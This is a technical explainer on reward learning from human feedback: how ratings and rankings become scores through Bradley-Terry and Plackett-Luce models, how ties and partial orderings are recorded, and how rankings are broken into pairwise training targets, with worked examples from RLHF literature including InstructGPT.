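# Absolute and relative human feedback: turning rankings and partial orderings into scores for reward learning

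## What are absolute and relative feedback, and why must they become scores?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to maximise the total reward. In a video game the reward can be the points on the screen, but many tasks have no points to count. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer could compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings with a formula, but such formulas often reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

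Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with people's judgements. A person, the rater, watches what the agent did and rates it, or watches two attempts and picks the better one. A judgement of one thing on its own is absolute feedback, and a comparison of two or more things is relative feedback. The training algorithm can't use either directly, because it needs a number for every behaviour the agent might produce, including those no rater has seen.

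### From judgements to a trained policy

Christiano and colleagues train a reward model on human judgements. The model is a function, in their case a neural network, that assigns a number to a behaviour. A rater could instead supply the reward directly by grading every action as it happens, but they reject this because their agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and grading it all would take too much human time.

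Their system runs three processes at once. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to maximise the sum of the predicted rewards. The second cuts pairs of short segments out of the agent's trajectories (its sequences of states and actions) and shows them to a rater as clips of one or two seconds. The third fits the reward network to all the comparisons collected so far. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the rewards for the rest.

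*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, applied the same plan to text, with a prompt in place of the state and a whole written answer in place of the action. Raters first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Raters then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts. To build the reward model, the researchers took the fine-tuned network, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained it to output a single number. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and the learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

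Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the aim of that last stage as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is a penalty, of strength $\tau$, for drifting away from that earlier model. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts too far may exploit its mistakes.

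Judgements must become scores because the first term is an average over all the answers that the policy might write, and a comparison such as "this one is better than that one" cannot be averaged. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. These methods rewrite the reward in terms of the policy (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*), so the algebra still contains a score.

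### One target or several

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, offer the most careful definitions of the two kinds of feedback. The target $\mathcal{T}$ is whatever a piece of feedback is about: a single state and action, a segment, a whole trajectory, a written answer, or a set of these. A feedback instance attaches a feedback value $r_{fb}$ to a target. The two kinds then differ in the number of things in the target and in the type of value:

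$$\text{absolute: } |\mathcal{T}| = 1,\; r_{fb} \in \mathbb{N},\ \mathbb{R} \text{ or } \{0, 1, -1\} \qquad\quad \text{relative: } |\mathcal{T}| > 1,\; r_{fb} \in \{>, <, =\}$$

Absolute feedback assigns a value to one target, while relative feedback relates several targets to each other. In an example from Metz and colleagues, the owner of a household robot gives absolute feedback by telling it that it handled the duster badly, and relative feedback by telling it that it used the duster much better than last time.

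The line between absolute and relative feedback is sometimes unclear. A rater who scores ten trajectories in a row will probably judge the tenth with the other nine in mind, so one could argue that all such feedback is relative. Metz and colleagues consider this argument but count feedback as relative only if the rater explicitly contrasts targets in an immediate shared context. This rule is sensible for sorting data, but other targets may still influence a score that counts as absolute. Absolute feedback is also not necessarily more detailed than relative feedback. A thumbs-up button offers two options, as does a choice between two answers, and Metz and colleagues treat the number of possible responses as a separate dimension.

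The formalism also has a small mismatch, because Metz and colleagues generally define a feedback instance as a mapping from a target to a real number, yet in the relative case the value is a relation. Regression fits a function to known numbers, so it can use ratings almost unchanged, but a relation such as ">" needs a further model to connect it to scores.

### Order and size

A second distinction concerns what the data say about differences. Ordinal data give only an order. Cardinal data also say how large the differences are. It is tempting to equate absolute with cardinal and relative with ordinal, but all four combinations exist:

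| | Ordinal | Cardinal |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** | A rater gives an answer 4 out of 5 | A rater would pay $3 for an answer |
| **Relative** | A rater finds answer A better than answer B | A rater would pay $2 to have answer A instead of answer B |

Even a numerical rating gives only an order. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical five-point scale on which 5 stands for an excellent answer, 3 for an acceptable one and 1 for a very poor one. These numbers label ordered verbal categories, so the step from "very poor" to "poor" may not be as large as the step from "good" to "excellent". Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, likewise point out that an answer rated 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than one rated 5.

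Whitfill and Slocum used money because it has equal steps. They asked five raters how much they would pay to get one answer rather than another, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. This feedback is relative, since every judgement concerns a pair. It is also cardinal, but only if each extra dollar is worth the same to the rater. The raters stated these amounts without actually paying them.

Graded comparisons cause further confusion. Lambert describes a scale that runs from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better", which the interface stores as an integer from 1 to 5. The integer describes a relation between two answers, even though it looks like a rating. It is still ordinal, because nothing fixes how much larger the gap is for "much better" than for "better".

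The literature does not use "cardinal" and "ordinal" consistently. The statistical papers *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) call all numerical scoring cardinal and all comparing ordinal. Yu and colleagues and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) use "ordinal feedback" specifically for graded comparisons. Calling all numerical scoring cardinal also hides an assumption, since averaging star ratings treats the steps between them as equal. Researchers separately dispute whether comparisons can reveal the strength of a preference.

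### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose a household robot clears a table four times, and a rater ranks the four trajectories A, B, C and D from best to worst. A reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. These scores put the trajectories in the right order, but training needs a finer measure of how well the scores fit the rater's judgements. That measure requires a rule for turning scores into predictions about what a rater will choose.

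The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It starts by giving each target $i$ a positive strength $w_i$ and assumes that a target wins a comparison in proportion to its share of the combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so one sets $w_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

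$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For A against B the difference in scores is $2 - 1 = 1$, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.731$. The model thus predicts that a rater will pick A about 73 times in 100. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

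The remaining 27% allows for disagreement among raters. In the InstructGPT project, raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and received detailed instructions.

Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Because a product of many probabilities is awkward to handle, one takes the logarithm and flips the sign, which turns the task into minimising a loss. For a comparison that target $w$ won and target $l$ lost, the loss is

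$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

If the rater picks A over B, the loss is $-\log 0.731 \approx 0.313$. If the rater picks B, it is $-\log 0.269 \approx 1.313$. When A wins, the slope of the loss makes each training step raise A's score and lower B's in proportion to $1 - 0.731 = 0.269$, the probability the model had given to B winning. If A had already been five points ahead, that probability would be below 0.01 and the comparison would barely change the scores. Liu and colleagues note that for a reward model that is linear in its features, this procedure is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between the two answers' features. The related Plackett-Luce model handles whole rankings.

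For trajectories, Christiano and colleagues take the score to be the sum of the predicted rewards at each step. They also found it helpful to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some errors even when the choice is obvious. Without this assumption, the formula implies that the error rate falls to zero as the gap in scores grows.

The sum of rewards may be the wrong quantity to put into the formula. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Two segments of two steps each have the same total, −2, so the Bradley-Terry model gives each an even chance of being preferred. Yet most people would choose a segment that heads for the goal over one that wanders off. Knox and colleagues keep the logistic curve but replace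 the sum of rewards with the segment's regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. In their grid-world experiment, regret predicted human raters' choices better than the sum of rewards did.

### The missing zero point

The Bradley-Terry probability depends on the scores only through their difference. If one adds the same constant $c$ to every score, the constant cancels:

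$$\sigma\big((r_i + c) - (r_j + c)\big) = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Adding ten to all four scores, making them 12, 11, 10 and 9, leaves the prediction for A against B at 0.731. The other predictions and the loss don't change either, so no number of comparisons can show which set of scores is right. D's negative score doesn't mean D is bad, since D may clear the table well and still rank last of the four.

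With language models, the freedom is even greater because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) explains that one can therefore add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any comparison. If a poem scores 3 and tax advice scores 1, that does not show that the poem is the better answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that one should test a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and on the behaviour it leads to, rather than read its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

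Comparisons do not always fix even the differences between scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that, for a fixed set of items, the best-fitting scores are unique up to an added constant if the comparisons are strongly connected. This means that if we draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of each comparison, we can follow arrows from any item to any other. If raters compared A only with B, and C only with D, both scores in one pair could rise or fall by the same amount without changing the fit. The single ranking of A to D also fails the condition, because A never loses and so no arrow leads away from it. Wider gaps always fit that ranking better, so no finite scores fit it best. The scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 should therefore be read as the output of a model trained on many judgements, not as the solution for this one ranking.

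The missing zero often doesn't matter. In the objective for language models, adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes the average reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Engineers then pick a zero by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero, and the InstructGPT researchers shifted the rewards so that answers written by raters scored zero on average.

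Adding a constant to the reward for every step does matter when episodes can differ in length. Suppose again that a task costs one point per step, and that the robot can finish in 5 steps or in 20. The totals are −5 and −20, so the shorter route is better. If we add two points to every step, the totals become +5 and +20, and the longer route is better. Both reward functions give the same comparisons between segments of equal length, because the extra points raise both sides equally. Knox and colleagues prove that, when trajectories can differ in length, comparisons based on summed rewards are not guaranteed to identify a reward function whose best policy is the right one, even with unlimited data.

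Ratings do set the level of the scores. Suppose the rater had given A, B, C and D 5, 4, 3 and 2 stars, and we train the reward model to minimise the squared difference between score and rating. Each of the four scores is then 3 too low, giving a squared error of 9 each, and adding 3 to all of them reduces the error to zero. The same shift would not change the Bradley-Terry loss. However, the regression treats the stars as evenly spaced numbers, which an ordinal scale does not justify.

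## How are rankings, ties and partial orderings recorded?

When a rater puts four trajectories in order, the software can store only which trajectories the rater saw and how the rater related them. Later steps cannot recover a distinction that this record leaves out. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard format for these records. In its interface, a person watches an agent's episodes, which are complete trajectories, and can rate them, drag them into an order, correct them or demonstrate something better. The software translates all of this feedback into the standard format so that a reward model can learn from several kinds of feedback.

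### The RLHF-Blender record

An abstract grammar defines the format:

$$\text{FB} \rightarrow \langle\, T \mid \{T_1, T_2, \dots\},\ \text{CL},\ \text{Info},\ \text{Meta-Data}\,\rangle$$

The first slot holds one or more targets, each of which can be a state, a segment, an episode or the agent's behaviour as a whole. CL, the content level, is "instance" if the feedback concerns the behaviour itself and "feature" if it concerns some aspect of it, such as a region of the image. Info holds the feedback value, which for an evaluation is a score or a ranking. The metadata include a timestamp and a user ID, and can also include the rater's comments or uncertainty.

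For relative feedback, the record contains a list of targets and a rank index for each. Suppose that one rater prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, and that another ranks all four of the household robot's attempts to clear a table:

| Field | Comparison | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | [A, B] | [A, B, C, D] |
| Granularity | episode | episode |
| Relation | relative | relative |
| Content level | instance | instance |
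| Intention | evaluate | evaluate |
| Rank indices | [1, 2] | [1, 2, 3, 4] |
| Metadata | 10:02, user 7 | 10:05, user 8 |

The targets can be listed in any order. The list [B, D, A, C] with the indices [2, 4, 1, 3] records the same ranking. The Python classes that Metz and colleagues publish have no field for whether 1 marks the best target (as it does here) or the worst, so users of the data must already know. The classes also lack the user ID that the grammar specifies. Without it, nobody can tell whether two conflicting records come from one person or two.

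### What rank indices cannot express

Rank indices can record any total order, which ranks every pair of targets without ties, and any weak order, which allows ties. If the rater finds B and C equally good, the indices become [1, 2, 2, 3].

Whole-number indices cannot leave two targets unrelated, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Suppose a rater prefers A to B and C to D, and gives no other judgement. These preferences form a partial order, which may leave some pairs unrelated. Giving A, B, C and D the indices [1, 2, 1, 2] preserves both preferences but adds four relations that the rater never stated: A ties with C, B ties with D, A beats D, and C beats B. Other indices could add different relations, but always four. Metz and colleagues call the ordering in their record partial, but a single list of indices can hold only a weak order, in which every pair is either ranked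 or tied. Recording the two comparisons separately would avoid the problem.

Converting a partial order into ranks has the same effect. *Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data* (2024) describes a method that draws the order as a graph, with an arrow from each better item to each worse one, and ranks each item by the length of the longest path that ends at it. If a rater prefers A to B, B to D, and A to C, the ranks are 0 for A, 1 for B, 1 for C and 2 for D. This places C level with B and ahead of D, although the rater never compared C with either.

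### Ordered pairs and graphs

A set of ordered pairs, with the better target first, records a partial ordering without filling in missing comparisons. The last example becomes {(A, B), (B, D), (A, C)}, and a graph with one arrow per pair contains the same information. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) store preferences as such pairs in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) represents partial orderings as directed acyclic graphs, in which no path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

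LEOPARD, the algorithm of Brown and colleagues, shows why it is useful to be able to leave some pairs unordered. A person demonstrates how to do a task, and can also demonstrate how to fail at it. The algorithm ranks every good demonstration above all the agent's own trajectories, and every failed one below them. With one good demonstration, one failed demonstration and three agent trajectories, this orders seven of the ten pairs. The other three stay unordered because nobody has compared the agent's trajectories with each other. In Cliffwalking, one of the test environments, the agent could easily do as badly as the failed demonstrations, so the researchers removed the ordering between the agent's trajectories and the failures. In this example, that would leave four ordered pairs.

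Some pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats D, any consistent ordering must place A above D. Adding every implied pair to the recorded ones gives the transitive closure. A full ranking from A to D can therefore be stored as just (A, B), (B, C) and (C, D), since the closure supplies (A, C), (A, D) and (B, D). Marking which pairs the rater stated is still useful, because someone who judged A against B and B against D may never have seen A and D together.

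### How cycles arise

If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the transitive closure places A above itself, and no rank indices fit the preferences. Separate comparisons can produce such a cycle, but a drag-and-drop ranking cannot, because the interface puts all the targets on one line.

A rater whose underlying preferences are consistent can still produce a cycle. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the rater answers each comparison independently with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is $0.731 \times 0.731 \times 0.119 \approx 0.064$. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so about 13% of such triples of comparisons form a cycle.

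Raters also contradict each other. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) counts how often each item ranks above each other item and writes the count on the arrow between them. If one person ranks three targets B, A, C and another ranks them A, B, C, the graph has arrows of weight one from A to B and from B to A, and arrows of weight two from A and B to C. The graph summarises the data well but is no longer an ordering. Brown and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating every comparison as a separate ordering of two targets. The record can then contain contradictions, and the reward model is trained to produce the scores that best fit all the comparisons.

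### Common formats and the pairs they imply

Raters don't always give a full ranking. They may name only the best few targets in order (top-k), only the best one (best of K), or only the best and the worst. They may also sort the targets into ordered groups. The table shows what one answer in each format implies for four targets, where AB means that A beats B. The last column gives the number of possible answers.

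| Format | Answer | Implied preferences | Unrelated pairs | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD | none | 24 |
| Top two, in order | A, then B | AB, AC, AD, BC, BD | C and D | 12 |
| Best of four | A | AB, AC, AD | B and C, B and D, C and D | 4 |
| Best and worst | A best, D worst | AB, AC, AD, BD, CD | B and C | 12 |
| Groups with ties | A, then B and C level, then D | AB, AC, AD, BD, CD | none (B ties with C) | 75 |

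The last two answers imply the same five preferences, so a careless programmer could store both as [1, 2, 2, 3], even though the rater judged B and C equally good in one and gave no judgement on how they compare in the other.

### How much information a ranking holds

Four targets have $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ possible total orders. If all are equally likely beforehand, learning which one the rater chose gives $\log_2 24 \approx 4.58$ bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The ranking orders six pairs but gives fewer than six bits, because some of the pairwise answers follow from others. For example, if the rater places A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. Of the $2^6 = 64$ possible patterns of six yes-or-no answers, only 24 are rankings, and the other 40 contain a cycle.

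The gap between the number of pairs in a ranking and the bits of information it gives widens as the list grows. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, or 18.47 bits, but form 36 pairs, so counting each pair as a bit would almost double the information. Similarly, choosing the best of four targets implies three preferences but gives only two bits, since there are four possible answers.

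These figures are upper limits, because the possible orders are rarely equally likely. If the robot drops all the plates in D, everyone will rank D last. The rater's ranking then adds only the order of the other three, which carries at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits.

### Ties, "cannot compare" and "not asked"

A pair can lack a winner because the rater found both targets equally good, could not compare them, or was never asked to. In a weak order, if B ties with C and A beats B, then A also beats C. But if the rater cannot compare B and C, A beating B implies nothing about A and C.

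Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell". In the pendulum-balancing task, contractors were told to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen over, and many "can't tells", where it was off the side of the screen. The database held triples $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, in which $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two segments and $\mu$ divides a weight of 1 between them. The winner received all the weight, and a tie gave each segment half. The database excluded pairs marked "can't tell", so the training data did not distinguish them from pairs that nobody had seen.

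*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a platform for collecting feedback, uses similar triples with the labels (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). It has no separate label for a rater who cannot compare the segments, so if that rater chooses (0.5, 0.5), the response is recorded as a tie.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add incomparability as a fourth outcome, written $\parallel$, beside preference in either direction and indifference, written $\approx$. The records for B and C then differ as follows:

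| What happened | Rank indices | Christiano and colleagues | Drago and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater found them equally good | same index | (0.5, 0.5) | $\approx$ |
| The rater could not compare them | no valid entry | no entry | $\parallel$ |
| Nobody asked | no valid entry | no entry | no entry |

Drago and colleagues distinguish two reasons a rater might be unable to choose. The information may be incomplete or the question unclear, as with the pendulum off the screen. Or the rater may understand both options well and find that they conflict, as when one car drives faster and another more safely. They argue that the second case is useful evidence about a conflict between goals, and that discarding it treats a rational answer as an error. But the symbol $\parallel$ doesn't show which reason applied, so a dataset that mixes the two would need a separate field for the reason.

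Some interfaces combine a comparison with an absolute judgement. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, lets them vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote places both answers below some standard without comparing them to each other. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of models, this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed the same. Anyone who stored both kinds of vote as draws would see draws become more common and might wrongly conclude that the models were becoming more alike.

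A draw can mislead if the record omits the question. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three datasets from the same platform, in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. Rating systems usually respond to a draw by moving the two models' ratings closer together. Yet draws were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the models' ratings made little difference. A draw on an easy question is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally able, though it can still be good evidence that their answers are equally good, which is what matters for training a reward model.

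Missing data are ambiguous when the record omits which items the rater saw. PrefLib's *Format Specification*, which sets the file formats for a public library of preference data, has separate file types for complete and incomplete orders. PlackettLuce's *Read Preflib Election Data Files*, a help page for a statistics package, notes that the incomplete types do not distinguish a full ranking of a few items from the top of a longer ranking. If a file contains only "A, B", the rater may have seen just those two targets, which gives one preference, or may have seen all four and named the best two, which gives five.

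Completing a partial ranking adds comparisons that the voter did not record. PrefLib offers two versions of the votes from Dublin North in Ireland's 2002 election, which had 12 candidates. The original omits unranked candidates, and the second version ties them for last place. For a voter who ranked three candidates, the original implies three pairwise preferences. The second version adds 27 preferences for ranked over unranked candidates and 36 ties among the other nine. The 27 preferences are plausible, since the voter could have ranked anyone on the ballot, but nothing shows that the voter considered the other nine equally good. PrefLib labels such files "imbued" to warn users that they contain added information.

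In their later framework, Metz and colleagues note that when people can comment whenever they like, one can interpret a lack of feedback as agreement. This requires logging everything the person saw, because answers alone don't show whether someone who gave no feedback was satisfied or never watched.

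## How is a ranking turned into pairwise training targets?

The Bradley-Terry loss takes one winner and one loser at a time, so researchers usually split a ranking of four trajectories into pairs and train on each pair as if a rater had judged it separately. Statisticians call this rank breaking, and they used it to save computation before it became common in reward learning. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) calculated in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that the computation per ranking grows with the square of its length when fitting all the pairs, but with the cube of its length in every round of fitting for the classical method, which fits whole rankings.

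### Which pairs to keep

Azari Soufiani and colleagues describe a breaking as a graph whose points are the positions in a ranking. A line between positions 1 and 3 means keeping the comparison between the targets ranked first and third. The table shows the main options for the ranking A, B, C, D, where AB means A beats B.

| Breaking | Pairs from A, B, C, D | Number of pairs from nine targets |
|---|---|---|
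| All pairs | AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD | 36 |
| Neighbours only | AB, BC, CD | 8 |
| Winner against the rest | AB, AC, AD | 8 |
| Top against bottom | AD | 1 |
| Disjoint pairs | for example AC and BD | 4 |

The pairs of neighbouring items in a ranking are not always enough to estimate the scores behind it, even though all the other pairs follow from them by transitivity.

### The loss for all pairs

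With all pairs, the loss for one ranking is the sum of the Bradley-Terry losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \text{ above } j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

If the reward model scores A, B, C and D as 2, 1, 0 and −1, the six pairs have only three different gaps:

| Gap in scores | Pairs | Predicted probability | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB, BC, CD | 0.731 | 0.3133 |
| 2 | AC, BD | 0.881 | 0.1269 |
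| 3 | AD | 0.953 | 0.0486 |

The total loss is 1.242, and the mean is 0.207 per pair. Most of the loss comes from pairs of neighbouring items in the ranking, because the model's predicted probabilities for those pairs are closest to 0.5.

The slope of this loss with respect to an item's score is proportional to the difference between the item's actual and predicted wins. A won three comparisons and its predicted total was 0.731 + 0.881 + 0.953 = 2.565, so training pushes its score up in proportion to the difference, 0.435. B won two against a prediction of 1.881, so its upward push is smaller, at 0.119. C and D are pushed down by 0.119 and 0.435. Training moves each score until the item's predicted wins match its actual wins. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove the same result in terms of ranks: at the best fit, each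 item's average observed rank equals its average predicted rank.

### Six pairs from one judgement

Adding up the six losses would be correct if the rater had made six independent judgements, but one mistake in a ranking can reverse several pairs. For example, if the rater looked away when the robot dropped the plates in D and therefore ranked D first, the pairs AD, BD and CD would all be reversed.

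The pairs are dependent even if the rater makes no such mistake. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and the rater orders them at random. A beats C in half of the six possible rankings. A beats B in three rankings (ABC, ACB and CAB), and A beats C in two of those. Learning that A beat B therefore raises the probability that A beat C from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas independent comparisons would leave it at 1/2. Counting six pairs as six independent observations overstates the evidence.

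Multiplying the pair probabilities also assigns some probability to impossible results. For the scores above, the product for the ranking A, B, C, D is $0.731^3 \times 0.881^2 \times 0.953 \approx 0.289$. The products for all 24 possible rankings sum to only about 0.72. The other 0.28 goes to the 40 patterns of pairwise answers that contain a cycle. If the four scores are equal, as they might be before training, the cyclic patterns get 40/64, or 62.5%, of the probability.

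Long rankings also outweigh short ones in the loss. A ranking of nine targets contributes 36 terms and a ranking of four contributes six, so the longer ranking counts six times as much. But it holds only about four times as much information (at most 18.47 bits against 4.58). Dividing each ranking's loss by its number of pairs overcorrects, because a ranking of nine then counts no more than a single comparison.

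Khetan and Oh's *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* offers a compromise, weighting each comparison by one over the number of items ranked below the winner. In the ranking A, B, C, D, each of A's three wins counts a third, each of B's two wins counts a half, and C's win over D counts in full. The total weight is therefore 3 for a ranking of four items and 8 for a ranking of nine. In simulations where each person ranked the top few of 128 items, these weights were as accurate as fitting the rankings without splitting them into pairs, while equal weights were less accurate.

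### When breaking recovers the right scores

Dependence makes the estimates less certain, but it need not make them systematically wrong. A method is consistent if its estimates approach the true values as the data grow. Whether a breaking is consistent depends on how people produce rankings, and most of the theory assumes the Plackett-Luce model. In this model, a rater picks a target from the whole list to rank first, then picks the next from those remaining, and so on, each time choosing a target with probability proportional to its strength $w_i = e^{r_i}$. Equivalently, the rater perceives each target's score with some independent random error and sorts by the perceived scores.

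Under this model, the probability that A ranks above B equals the Bradley-Terry probability, whatever else is on the list. Each pair therefore has the right average, and so does the sum over all pairs. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that breaking a ranking into all its pairs is consistent, as is comparing the winner with each of the other items, but that using only pairs of neighbouring items is inconsistent unless all the true scores are equal.

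The reason is that whether two targets are neighbours depends on how the ranking came out. Take three trajectories with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. A should beat C 88% of the time. When it does, B often lands between them, and neighbours-only breaking drops the comparison. When A and C do end up next to each other, A wins only 81% of the time. Keeping only the top and bottom has the opposite effect, because two targets rarely end up at the ends in the wrong order. The table shows what happens with an unlimited number of rankings:

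| Breaking | Share of kept A–C comparisons that A wins | Fitted gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.881 | 2.0 |
| Winner against the rest | 0.881 | 2.0 |
| Neighbours only | 0.806 | 1.6 |
| Top against bottom | 0.953 | 3.0 |

The order is right in every row, so a biased breaking may do no harm if only the order matters. But policy training trades off differences in reward against each other and against the penalty for drifting, so the size of the gaps affects what the policy learns.

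*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) shows that under Plackett-Luce, a breaking is consistent if and only if, for each position it uses, it weights the comparisons with all lower positions equally. The weights may differ between positions, so Khetan and Oh's scheme is consistent. If the rater's errors instead follow a normal distribution, the paper proves that a breaking is consistent only if it uses all pairs with equal weights, with the pair probabilities changed to match. Equal weights are less precise under Plackett-Luce but safer when the right model is unknown.

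Real rankings may fit neither model. Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their methods on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Using all pairs from each ranking gave scores closer to those from the classical method than using only neighbouring pairs did, but the scores did not converge to the classical ones as the sample grew. The researchers attribute this to the Plackett-Luce model's poor fit to the sushi data.

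Incomplete rankings are another exception. If people only sort items into groups, Khetan and Oh show that giving equal weight to every implied pair can leave an error that no amount of data removes. They add that a biased method can still be more accurate on a small sample, because its estimates vary less.

All these theorems concern a fixed set of items, each with its own free score, that many people rank. When a reward model is trained on text, each answer usually appears in only one ranking, so the model must learn from features that answers share. The theorems show which breakings have the right target on average, but not how well a large network will generalise from a limited number of rankings.

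### Disjoint pairs

Using each trajectory in only one comparison avoids most of the dependence. For example, four trajectories can be paired as A with C and B with D. If the rater's error about each trajectory is independent of the others, the outcomes of the two comparisons are independent too. With this pairing, the mistake about D would affect one pair instead of three.

The pairing must not depend on the ranking. Pairing first with second and third with fourth also uses each target once, but it pairs only neighbours, which reintroduces their bias. Pairing at random before anyone looks at the order avoids this.

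This method discards most of the information in the ranking. Two pairs carry at most two bits, compared with 4.58 for the full order. With nine targets, one drops out and four of the 36 pairs remain. The two remaining pairs in the example also don't show how A compares with B, so the reward model has to learn this from other rankings or from features that the trajectories share. The method also doesn't remove errors that affect the whole session. A rater who prefers fast robots to careful ones will apply that preference to both pairs, so the pairs are independent only after accounting for it.

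### How InstructGPT used its rankings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a practical case of the dependence problem. People ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which produced comparisons faster than showing two answers at a time, and the reward model was trained on all the pairs. When the pairs from every prompt were first shuffled into one dataset, the model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it learned the training comparisons too closely and did worse on new ones.

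Their explanation is that each answer appears in several pairs. In a ranking of nine answers, each one is in eight comparisons, so a single pass through the shuffled data can update the model on the same answer eight times. Their models tended to overfit after one pass even without this repetition.

They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example and dividing the loss by the number of pairs. For the four trajectories above, the loss is the mean, 0.207. The model is updated once for the whole ranking, in a step that combines the effects of all the pairs. It also processes each answer only once, so nine answers take nine passes through the network instead of the 36 they count for separate pairs. They report much better accuracy on held-out comparisons but give no figures.

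Grouping the pairs stops the repeated updates but doesn't make the pairs independent, because a rater's mistake about one answer still affects every pair that contains that answer. According to Lambert, the typical practice since then has been to keep a prompt's pairs in the same batch and average them.

### Pipelines from 2025 and 2026

Recent projects differ in how they break rankings into pairs. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) comes closest to using all pairs. It covers 100 legal questions, each with six sets of retrieved documents, and compares every pair of candidate answers. The 3,600 comparisons imply four answers for each combination of question and document set. A fixed rule picks the winner by checking first whether the model was right to answer at all, then whether the documents support the answer, then correctness and completeness. About two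 thirds of the comparisons were ties, which the researchers discarded, leaving 1,220 pairs.

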